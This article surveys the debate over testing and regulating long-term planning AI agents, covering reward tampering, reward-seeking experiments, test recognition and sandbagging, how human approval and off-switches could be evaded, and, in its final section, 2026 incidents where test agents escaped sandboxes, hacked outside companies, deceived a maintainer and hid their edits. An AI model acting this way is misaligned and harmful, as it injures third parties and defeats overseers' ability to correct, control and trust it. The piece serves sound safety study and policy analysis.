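# The limits of testing long-term planning agents for dangerous capabilities

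## Long-term planning agents and the tests applied to them

A long-term planning agent is an AI system designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to best serve a given goal over a long period. The term comes from *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), an article in *Science* by Cohen, Kolt and three others, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The article called on governments to forbid developers to build such agents above some level of capability, and to strictly control the resources needed to build them. It argued that these measures were needed because tests would probably fail to reveal the danger.

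This reverses the usual order, in which regulators of drugs, cars and airliners examine a product that already exists. A year earlier, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) had set out a similar scheme for AI in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. Developers would test a model for dangerous abilities and for a readiness to use them harmfully, and the results would inform decisions about training and release. Bengio and Noam Kolt co-wrote both that paper and the *Science* article, so they evidently see value in testing. The article's claim concerns only one class of system, long-term planning agents.

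### The 2024 proposal

The article appeared on 5 April 2024. Its lead author, Michael Cohen, was a research fellow at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. CHAI's short note on the article, *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), asks how anyone can learn whether a system would try to get round human control without giving it the opportunity during the test.

If tests of the finished agent cannot answer that, a rule has to rest on something else, and the authors chose what goes into the agent. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, quotes their criterion: a system counts as "dangerously capable" if its developers trained it "with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". A regulator could apply this without running the agent, but would need to know which capabilities are meant and what amount of resources is enough. Osogami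 notes that the authors did not specify the amount. The only concrete measure they suggested was training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

In the Center for AI Policy's *Michael K. Cohen on Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a podcast interview recorded that September, the host asked Cohen for the best boundary anyone could draw at present. His answer amounts to two research tasks still to be done: listing the dangerous capabilities that would show an agent could escape human control and take over infrastructure, and estimating the resources and training regime that would produce an agent with those capabilities. Cohen expected the resulting rule to cover some harmless agents, doubted that a very tight boundary was possible, and wanted the law relaxed as the science improved.

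### The definition taken apart

In the same interview, the host read out the article's definition of a long-term planning agent, and Cohen accepted it. Such an agent is "an algorithm designed to produce plans", and it prefers plan A to plan B when it expects A to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon".

"Designed" refers to what the developers were trying to make, so a system that occasionally happens to write a good plan does not qualify on that basis alone. The word does not imply any particular skill, and an agent can be designed for long-term planning and be bad at it. A program that schedules a reservoir's water releases to maximize electricity production over ten years would fit the definition but threaten nobody, which is why the proposal needs the extra words "sufficiently capable". Shevlane and colleagues, by contrast, list long-horizon planning as an ability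 that comes in degrees, with signs such as adapting to unexpected obstacles and handling new settings without much trial and error.

The agent ranks plans by its own expectation of success, and its goal can be anything. The definition doesn't require the agent to be hostile or even harmful. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that some conceivable long-term planning agents would be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody knows how to make them.

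The definition does not specify how long the planning horizon must be. Textbooks on AI grade agents by how far they look ahead. *Agent Design Space* ranges from agents that ignore the future, through "myopic" ones that look a single step ahead, to planners with no end point. A short horizon rules out certain conduct. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes, an agent that looks only N steps ahead will never invest in new capabilities that pay off after step N. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) singles out long-term planners as especially dangerous because a plan to take control from humanity would presumably be complicated and slow. A fast system may get through thousands of steps in an afternoon, so a legal definition would have to say whether it measures the horizon in steps or in days.

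### Four cases

Most of the hard cases involve reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The developers set up a number, the reward, that should express how satisfied they are. The algorithm tries out actions and learns to pick those that bring more of it. Nobody programs the solution itself. For this to work, as Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, point out, doing the task must earn more reward than anything else the agent could do. In symbols, if r(t) is the reward at step t, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

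r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T),

where T is the last step that counts.

Suppose that T lies years ahead. For example, a company might train an agent to run a business, giving it each day's profit as reward for a decade. This is a clear case of a long-term planning agent, since it will accept a bad first year if it expects a higher ten-year total. Cohen calls long-horizon reinforcement learners the central example in current research. The condition about the task also seems least likely to hold here, because over ten years the agent might get more reward by controlling the reward itself than by running the business.

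The horizon T can also be set at the end of the current session, as in Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, an agent designed by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave. Nothing the agent writes can affect the outside world until then, when it has already received all the reward it counts. It would therefore gain nothing by influencing the outside world, even if it understood that world perfectly. The agent makes plans and ranks them by expected success, so only its short horizon keeps it from meeting the definition of a long-term planning agent. The algorithm in the paper requires far too much computation to run. Cohen thinks that people could build a practical agent along these lines, at some commercial cost, because an agent in a sealed room can't easily trade with the rest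 of the economy.

In the boxed design, the formula the agent uses to choose its actions specifies the horizon. Developers of neural networks write no such formula for the finished model. They train it on short episodes and get whatever goals the training happens to produce. *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives the example of a model with five minutes to solve a mathematics problem. The time limit does not guarantee that, after five minutes, the model will stop caring whether the problem gets solved. Developers can shape training to punish goals that extend past the episode, but a short-horizon design may still produce a long-horizon agent, which a definition based on design would not cover.

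A model that only imitates human text also falls outside the definition, because its training does not reward any outcome in the world. If asked for a ten-year business plan, it produces the plan a person would probably have written, whether or not a better one exists. The host objected that predicting people well might take more than human ability. Cohen agreed, but said the model's output would not display that extra ability. A perfect imitator of an essayist might do enormous calculations and still write an essay no better than the essayist's. Cohen would therefore exempt pure imitators at any scale, but conceded that someone could retrain one toward another objective and so put its unused ability to work. The exemption would have to end as soon as that happened.

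That retraining is now ordinary practice for the fourth case, the language-model agent of 2026. Developers first train a network to predict text and then apply reinforcement learning to it. In 2024, Cohen called chatbots an "unholy hybrid", meaning that they were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones that owed their strength to imitation. Training has since shifted toward reinforcement learning. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, now works mostly on reinforcement learning.

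Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when a model drifts from the text predictor it started as, and the penalty is steep for actions to which the predictor gave very low probability. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for an idealised predictor, this penalty is a weak restraint in new situations. A good predictor cannot rule much out when something unprecedented happens, so it gives some probability even to behaviour that no human in its data would show, and the agent can adopt that behaviour with only a small penalty. The size of the penalty depends on how briefly the goal and the new event can be described, and hardly at all on how much human behaviour the predictor has seen. When Cohen and colleagues trained a real language model in this way, it did exploit the probability its predictor gave to such behaviour, with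 results they describe as bad but not catastrophic.

The evaluation group METR measures models by the time a human would need for the longest tasks they can complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's figures as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for the last. By November METR had to add far longer tasks. These figures measure human working time, so they are only indirect evidence of how far ahead the results considered in an agent's training lie. Reinforcement learning has worked best where a computer can check success at once, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm. Training on a reward that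 arrives after ten years would face an extreme form of this difficulty.

Still, the case is closer than it was in 2024. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. That model fairly clearly meets the first part of the definition. Whether it meets the last part depends on how a legislator defines "long". It probably does if "long" means a day of human work, but probably not if it means a year.

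There is some direct evidence on whether models rank plans by expected reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They made two copies of each snapshot and used invented documents to teach one copy that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task and the other that it rewards honesty. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise. With a late snapshot, the copy taught that the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy 9%. With an early snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model's behavior had come to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded. This may not hold for every model, since vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make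 Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Also, a model that seeks a high grade on its current task does not necessarily plan a decade ahead.

### Capability, propensity and two kinds of test

The broken promises illustrate the difference between capability, which is what a system can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do when it has a choice. Much of the debate depends on this distinction. Both copies of the late snapshot could keep or break a promise, but they differed in propensity. Capability and propensity need not change together. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how often models choose harmful tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safe conduct. It measured a rate of 2.2% for o3 under standard conditions, while models with similarly low scores reached rates as high as 59.3% under pressure.

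Propensities must be measured differently from capabilities. More capability never hurts on a task, so in the standard statistical model the chance of success rises steadily as ability exceeds difficulty. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes a model for propensities in which each task has a lower and an upper bound, and a system does well when its tendency lies between them. An investment adviser, for example, can fail by being too cautious or not cautious enough.

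A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a system can do something dangerous, or a harmless stand-in for it. Shevlane and colleagues describe a game called "Make-me-say", in which a language model must get an unsuspecting person to say a word chosen beforehand. A model that wins regularly has some skill at manipulation, and the game does not harm the person.

Adversarial testing is a search for situations in which a system behaves badly. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on faulty tasks that encouraged cheating. The model refused ordinary requests to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, but complied when the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view. The researchers had found a condition that changed the model's behavior without changing its abilities.

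Shevlane and colleagues recommend treating a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its goals are bad. They would still allow its release given very strong assurance about its propensities. The 2024 proposal makes the same assumption but argues that no one can yet provide that assurance for a capable long-term planner.

### When a test can come

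Developers can test at four points: before training, when the agent does not yet exist; during training; before their own staff begin to use the agent; and before release.

The most familiar tests take place before release. Before the public release of GPT-4 and Claude, for instance, the evaluation group ARC Evals checked whether the models could spread copies of themselves. By the time of release, a model may have been in use inside the company for months, so Shevlane and colleagues suggest that internal use could also require a prior evaluation. Evaluations can also miss failures. During limited internal use of OpenAI's long-running model, staff saw failures of a kind that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on them, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

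Some checks happen earlier, during training. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón*, Anthropic noticed in February 2026 that its Mythos Preview model was addressing comments to a "reviewer" on tasks that had none, and was piling up caveats because a reward meant for honesty reinforced them. The company went back to a snapshot from three days before and changed the training tasks. Checking at this stage is early enough for most purposes but late for the 2024 proposal, because reinforcement learning works by having the agent act, so an agent already exists and has been acting since the run began.

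Before a planned model is trained, developers can run only other models. Shevlane and colleagues advise them to study earlier systems and small experimental versions, and to forecast from these what the planned model will be able to do. They add that some capabilities emerge only at larger scale, with no sign of them in smaller models.

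## The argument that testing such an agent is dangerous or uninformative

Cohen and colleagues expect tests of a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent to miss the danger. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A capable agent with a long horizon gains by removing threats to its goal, including people who could switch it off or correct it.
2. A test shows whether the agent would do this only if the agent believes it has the opportunity.
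3. If the opportunity is real, the agent may take it and succeed, so the test is dangerous.
4. If the opportunity is fake and the agent sees through it, safe and unsafe agents both behave well, so the result tells the testers nothing.
5. Therefore no test is both safe and informative.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a fake opportunity that the agent mistakes for a real one would be both safe and informative. The argument needs the further premise that a sufficiently capable agent will see through any fake, or at least that testers cannot know whether it has. The article's claim that tests are "unlikely" to uncover the danger is weaker than step 5 and easier to defend.

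### Why an agent might seize its own reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes the most detailed case for the first step. It analyses an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes, and finds that the agent can never distinguish a message about its goal from what the message describes.

The agent that runs a business for ten years receives each day's profit as its reward. Accounting software calculates the profit and writes it into a computer's memory, where the learning algorithm reads it. Everything the agent has observed fits both the hypothesis that reward comes from making a profit and the hypothesis that it comes from having a large number in that piece of memory. The profit and the number have always matched, so the agent cannot tell from past experience which hypothesis is true.

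The agent could settle it by experiment, for example by changing the number on a bad day. Whether this is worth trying depends on the horizon. Suppose that honest work earns 0.6 a day, that the highest possible reward is 1, and that the experiment costs one day's reward. Let p be the probability the agent gives to the memory hypothesis. Ignoring the chance that someone notices, the experiment pays if

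p × (1 − 0.6) × (days left afterwards) > 0.6.

A long horizon makes even a very unlikely hypothesis worth checking. With ten days left, p has to exceed 1 in 6, but with ten years left it only has to exceed about 1 in 2,400.

The paper's conclusion depends on six assumptions, which Cohen defends one by one in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

| Assumption | An agent for which it could fail |
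|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does. | One too weak to match people at open-ended work |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally. | One that always plans for the worst plausible case |
| It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward comes from the physical signal. | One that has only ever seen chess positions |
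| Experiments that separate the two hypotheses are cheap. | One with a short horizon, or one that has stopped learning |
| If no theoretical argument can rule out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it. | One sealed in a room with its operator |
| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at a game, if winning is possible. | One no more capable than the people guarding it |

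Cohen also made deliberately optimistic estimates of how often the assumptions would fail among very advanced long-term agents whose makers took no care to avoid the problem. Cohen gave a 25% chance that the assumption about bias fails in at least 35% of these agents, but only a 3% chance that it fails in 90% of them, and a 10% chance that every one of these agents breaks at least one assumption. The last figure matters most because a single agent that satisfied all six assumptions would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

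An agent that has taken control of its reward can still lose that control, since someone might switch the agent off or restore the old software. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that the chance of an interruption never reaches zero, and that using more energy can always reduce it. This demand for energy is how the argument connects an agent falsifying its reward to human extinction. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an outcome in which the agent outcompetes people for energy and leaves none for growing food.

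Some researchers have tried to design agents with no incentive to tamper with their reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) discusses one proposed remedy, an agent that judges every plan by its present reward program and so has no reason to rewrite that program. Cohen's essay argues that such an agent could still feed the program false observations without changing it. Preventing that would require giving the agent a complete and accurate model of the world, which nobody can write.

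### Whether trained models pursue reward

*Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning would not come to value reward for its own sake. On this view, the training algorithm uses reward as a signal for adjusting the network. If a robot earns reward for picking up trash, the adjustment strengthens whatever computations led to that, such as recognising trash and moving toward it. The robot ends up with trash-related habits or aims, but the process doesn't require it to care about the reward or even represent it.

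Cohen replies with tasks in which an agent has to learn what earns reward as it works. For example, it might play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must guess from the rewards it receives what produced them and act on that guess, which amounts to deliberately pursuing reward. An agent that performs well across many settings must be able to do this, and Cohen expects it to discover that the strategy works elsewhere too. Cohen concedes that an agent trained only on chess could collect superhuman reward just by trying to win.

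The objectors also point out that most people do not devote their lives to stimulating the brain's reward system. Cohen answers that people are not pure reinforcement learners, because evolution gave them many drives directly, such as sexual attraction.

The video-game example shows that a capable agent needs the ability to pursue reward, but not that it would use that ability where its existing habits already work. Cohen's answer about people also helps the objectors, because a language model that first learned to predict human text isn't a pure reinforcement learner either. It enters reinforcement learning with many dispositions that reward did not create.

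But even if the objectors are right about reward, the first step of the argument may hold. Suppose training leaves a robot with the lasting aim of keeping a building free of trash. If it plans years ahead, it still has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown, because it cannot collect trash while switched off. Cohen and colleagues therefore attribute the incentive to thwart human control to long-term planning agents in general. To avoid this incentive, training would have to produce either habits without long-range aims or an aim that includes accepting correction, and nobody yet knows how to instil such an aim.

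Højmark and colleagues studied how far existing models pursue reward in an experiment with o3. A model that aims to help its users and a model that aims for a high grade behave alike whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. The researchers therefore define reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

The researchers trained the model on invented memos, articles and forum threads, about 4,600 for each party's supposed preference. They did this because a capable model might take a statement of the grader's preference in the prompt for a test, and act on what it thought the testers hoped to see. In early trials the documents described only one party, and the measurement failed. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favored a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership would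 endorse the law, and adopted the style. In the final design, the documents describe two parties who disagree, such as the grader and users, and two copies of the model learn opposite versions of the disagreement. The difference in how often the copies use a given style shows which party the model follows.

Most of the experiment concerned harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers paired the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law in every combination, and trained 36 copies of each of four o3 snapshots. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew in all its pairings as reinforcement learning went on. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the trend is probably not only due to later snapshots absorbing documents better.

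The broken promises described in the previous section extend the result from style to honesty. The same copies showed a similar gap on a second task, which gave them an incentive to falsify figures in a report to regulators. The gap is more informative than the absolute rates, because most of the copies broke fewer promises after training on the documents than before. The researchers suspect this drop occurred because so much text about honesty made honesty more salient.

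Two further models came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, which had trained them on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. The grader's influence on one feature of coding style rose during this training from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

The tasks were mostly short, and the trend over training comes from a single run. The method also needed a lot of adjustment, so Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the set-up was poor. This makes vigji's null result on Olmo 3 hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues' experiment supports the second step of the argument better than the first, since no model in it removed a threat to its reward or planned for years. It does show that a model's honesty can depend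 on what it believes the grader rewards. When it does, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how the model would behave if it held other beliefs.

### Offering a real opportunity

Testers could give an agent a real chance to escape and watch what it does. This is fairly safe with a weak agent, since any attempt would fail, but the result applies only to weak agents. With a capable agent, testers would need a way to stop it as soon as it showed what it was doing. Cohen's *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* considers two possible safeguards and rejects both.

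One safeguard is to have a person approve every action. But an agent trying to gain a great deal of power must avoid looking suspicious anyway, so its plan would already consist of actions a person would approve. Cohen adds that even a perfect automated version of the human overseer would not make the agent safe.

The other is an off-switch, built so that the agent makes decisions as if nobody could press it and therefore never tries to disable it. But before anyone has a reason to press the switch, the agent may have started another program elsewhere that keeps securing its reward, in which case switching off the original would achieve nothing. A competent planner would also avoid any plan that depended on contact with the original agent, since that contact could fail for many reasons.

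Both replies assume an agent that can hide a large scheme from people who are looking for one. That assumption is reasonable for the agent Cohen has in mind, which could take over infrastructure. It is much less reasonable for an agent at the level of a good human engineer, which the essay does not claim is dangerous. There may be a range of abilities in between where giving the agent a real opportunity under heavy guard would be informative at a modest risk. Nobody knows how wide that range is, or how to tell when an agent has left it.

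### Offering a fake opportunity

Testers could instead trick the agent by running it in a simulated environment where it seems to control real computers. If it tried to escape, they would find out without any harm being done. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which Bengio and Cohen co-wrote, accepts that this could work. An agent that believed a new version was about to replace it might act at once, even with a poor chance of success, and so reveal its aims. The paper advises doing such experiments only in isolation and with extreme care.

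Cohen objects in the Center for AI Policy interview that trickery "might work until it doesn't". Sooner or later, an agent will recognise that it is being tested and work out that only agents that pass get deployed. By then there could be hundreds of papers and years of success with the most advanced agents of the day, but all of it would be irrelevant to the first agent that sees through the trick.

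If 300 agents in a row had failed to recognize a certain kind of test, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 100 such agents would recognize it. But the estimate applies to the next agent only if that agent resembles the 300, and developers build each new agent to be more capable.

Cohen also expects the failure to be immediate, but this is less certain. If the ability to recognise tests develops gradually, testers may notice early signs of it. Some signs have already appeared in models that still write out their reasoning. Højmark and colleagues quote a model that thought a grader's stated preference was a trap. They also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview obtained an answer key without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious". Testers who saw such signs would at least know to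 stop trusting passes, but they still wouldn't know how the agent behaves when nobody is testing it.

The agent may behave well in a test even if it isn't sure that it is being tested. Suppose the business agent has concluded that the number in memory is what counts. Honest work earns 0.6 a day. A successful takeover would earn 1 a day, and a failed one would end in shutdown and earn nothing, so the agent should try only if its chance of success is above 60%. Suppose it would have a 90% chance if the opportunity were real, but thinks there is a 40% chance that the opportunity is staged. Its overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%, so it behaves. If its suspicion fell to 20%, its overall chance would be 72% and it would try.

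The same calculation may also help testers, because an agent in real use would hold back as long as it suspected a test. Frequent and realistic tests might therefore deter a dangerous agent even if they failed to expose it. However, an agent with a long horizon can wait until it is able to verify that an opportunity is not a test.

An unsafe agent might also pass a test without suspecting that it is being tested. Osogami describes an agent that acts harmlessly until a preset date, by which time its developers will have put it to use.

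The documents used in the o3 experiment suggest that testers could also trick an agent by changing its beliefs through training, so that nothing in the test itself would look staged. Højmark and colleagues think this approach could be used to study other dispositions, but are unsure it will keep working. A more advanced model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and suppress the behavior that would reveal its preferences. Cohen's point about the first agent to see through the trick would then apply here too.

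### How much a pass is worth

A numerical example shows what recognition does to a test. Suppose that half of all agents are unsafe and that safe agents pass 99% of the time. The test catches 90% of the unsafe agents that don't recognise it, and unsafe agents that do recognise it always pass. If q is the share of unsafe agents that recognise the test, an unsafe agent passes with probability

q + 0.1 × (1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.9q.

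By Bayes' rule, the probability that an agent is unsafe, given that it passed, is

(0.1 + 0.9q) / (0.1 + 0.9q + 0.99).

| Share of unsafe agents that recognise the test | Chance that an agent is unsafe if it passes | Chance that it is unsafe if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 99% |
| 10% | 16% | 99% |
| 50% | 36% | 98% |
| 90% | 48% | 90% |
| 100% | 50% | 0% |

Passing the test reduces the chance that an agent is unsafe from 50% to about 9% if no unsafe agent recognises the test, but leaves it at about 50% if all of them do.

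A failure remains informative at much higher rates of test recognition than a pass does. Even when 90% of unsafe agents recognise the test, an agent that fails it is unsafe nine times out of ten. The argument that testing is uninformative therefore applies only to passes. If a test is safe to run, developers have good reason to run it and to take a failure seriously. To rely on a pass, they would need to know q, which they can't learn from the pass itself.

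Repeating a test helps only against unsafe agents that don't recognise it. If none of them recognise it and repeated results are independent, three passes in a row reduce the chance that the agent is unsafe to about 0.1%. If one unsafe agent in ten recognises every test, that chance never falls below 9%, however many times the test is repeated. Making the test stricter doesn't help much either. When half of the unsafe agents recognise it, catching all of the others instead of 90% lowers the chance after a pass from 36% to 34%. Halving the share that recognise it, without making the test stricter, lowers the chance from 36% to 25%.

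The starting figure of one half is arbitrary. If only 1 agent in 100 is unsafe, the chance that an agent that passes is unsafe is still 1 in 100 when every unsafe agent recognises the test, and about 1 in 1,000 when none does. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites the aviation standard of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The units differ, but even 1 in 1,000 is a very high risk if the harm is human extinction. The case against building such agents therefore depends on both the size of the harm and the weakness of the tests.

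### What follows for policy

One response is to build systems that aren't agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI" made up of a model that generates theories to explain data and a program that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It has no goal to pursue in the world, so the first step of the argument would not apply to it. The correct probabilities are the single best solution to its training objective, and more computing power should bring the system closer to them. The authors therefore hope that it would become safer with scale.

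The paper also suggests using the Scientist AI to guard agents that people build anyway. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if the estimate were too high. This resembles the human approval that Cohen's earlier essay rejected, except that a human overseer judges whether an action looks harmful, while the Scientist AI is supposed to predict what the action will lead to. How well the Scientist AI works as a guard depends on how well it can predict the schemes of an agent that may be very capable.

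*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out its answers and reporting the results. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper argued that a powerful hypothesis generator will probably form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its picture of the world could have the same effect as persistent goals. If so, developers would again need to find out whether the system had a hidden goal.

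Another response keeps testing but changes what the tests measure. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose requiring pre-deployment tests of a system's degree of agency, which they treat as separate from its intelligence. They divide agency into preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without human guidance), and goal persistence (how doggedly it pursues a goal despite obstacles). Regulators would set limits for each field of use, insurers would charge more for higher agency, and an absolute ceiling would apply to all developers.

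To measure the dimensions, Boddy and Joseph would train probes, simple statistical classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activity. They would also use the probes to turn each dimension up or down. In principle this avoids the dilemma about opportunities, since the reading doesn't depend on what the agent chooses to do. Some evidence suggests that internal readings can reveal things a model doesn't say. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of this kind detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the model never mentioned grading.

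But Boddy and Joseph report no experiments, and say that the approach still needs validation. Developers would have to train the probes on systems whose agency they already understood, and could not be sure that the probes would work on a more capable system. The required tests would also check whether the system stays controllable under adversarial conditions, which raises the original dilemma that such tests are either dangerous or uninformative. In any case, an agent designed to pursue one goal for years would presumably score high on goal persistence, so a low ceiling on that score would prohibit much the same agents as the *Science* proposal.

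Osogami would instead limit how many steps an agent may take without human involvement. In the simplest version, regulators would allow sequences of T steps once experience had shown that sequences of T − 1 steps carry very low risk. This controls an agent's opportunities without requiring anyone to know its intentions. But an agent could behave well at every permitted length until it reached one long enough for its plan.

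The ban proposed by Cohen and colleagues is the strictest option. Mandatory reporting and controls on production would help governments enforce it. Cohen also told the Center for AI Policy that export controls on hardware and more openness about companies' safety tests could help in the meantime. Enforcement may be the hardest part. In an essay that used deliberately optimistic figures, Cohen gave only a 20% chance that governments would prevent the creation of such agents.

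The main objection to a ban is that it also stops harmless systems. Of the 100 agents in the numerical example, it would block all 50 safe ones. A test that no agent recognised would block 45 unsafe agents and an average of 0.5 safe agents, but let 5 unsafe agents through. Even compared with that test, the ban is better if one unsafe agent does more than about ten times as much harm as one safe agent does good. If every unsafe agent recognised the test, the ban would be better if one unsafe agent did at least about as much harm as one safe agent did good.

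Cohen accepts that a ban would catch some harmless agents. In the Center for AI Policy interview, he said that research on what separates agents that would take an opportunity to escape from agents that would decline it could reduce their number, but that governments can't wait for the results. Under the ban, however, scientists could experiment only on weaker agents, and by Cohen's reasoning, success with those agents might not carry over to stronger ones. Evidence strong enough to relax the ban would therefore have to include a theoretical reason to expect that it does.

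## Safe tests and realistic tests

Where testers run an agent largely determines how real an opportunity looks to it. Most testers use a sandbox, a computer isolated from other machines so that the agent can't affect anyone outside. Stricter isolation makes outsiders safer, but it also removes things the agent would have in real use, such as live websites, software to download and people to write to. Without these, the agent may fail a task it could otherwise manage, in which case the test understates its ability. The agent may also notice that they are missing and conclude that it is being tested.

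The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used to accept the risks of leaving internet access on when it measured models' hacking skill. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it did so because a capable human attacker would have that access. It also turned off the filters that developers use to block hacking in their released models, because it wanted to find out the most a model could do. Both choices were common among testers. In 2026, several similar tests reached people and companies that had no part in them.

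### Tests that reached real targets

The largest incident happened at OpenAI in July, while the company was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work offline and alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, then searched other companies' systems for solutions. One of those companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Most of the agents were copies of an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's released models. Redwood Research, which investigated with METR, counted roughly 1,200 agents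 on the improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

The agents broke in to cheat on the test. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they kept going for days because some had read the test's published code and told the others that the grader would check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, and the extra effort did not raise their scores.

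According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, and it rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI quarantined the research model and delayed its most advanced training runs. It now requires automatic monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever it tests a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. After a severe alert, staff must pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

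AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access, so they didn't have to break out of anything. It ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of a security alert on 28 July and disclosed the incident a week later. It then searched about 40,000 older transcripts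 for similar conduct, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports.

AISI's counts imply that Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These are poor estimates of how often the models would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, since one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. The prompt can't explain every case, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

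OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found four incidents (Anthropic, 2026). All occurred in hacking exercises that the same outside partner had built to test models before release. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped after it identified the accounts as real. Anthropic suspects that this was luck, because the model usually continued the attack when researchers re-ran it from earlier points in the transcript.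 The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day its search began, and later notified everyone affected.

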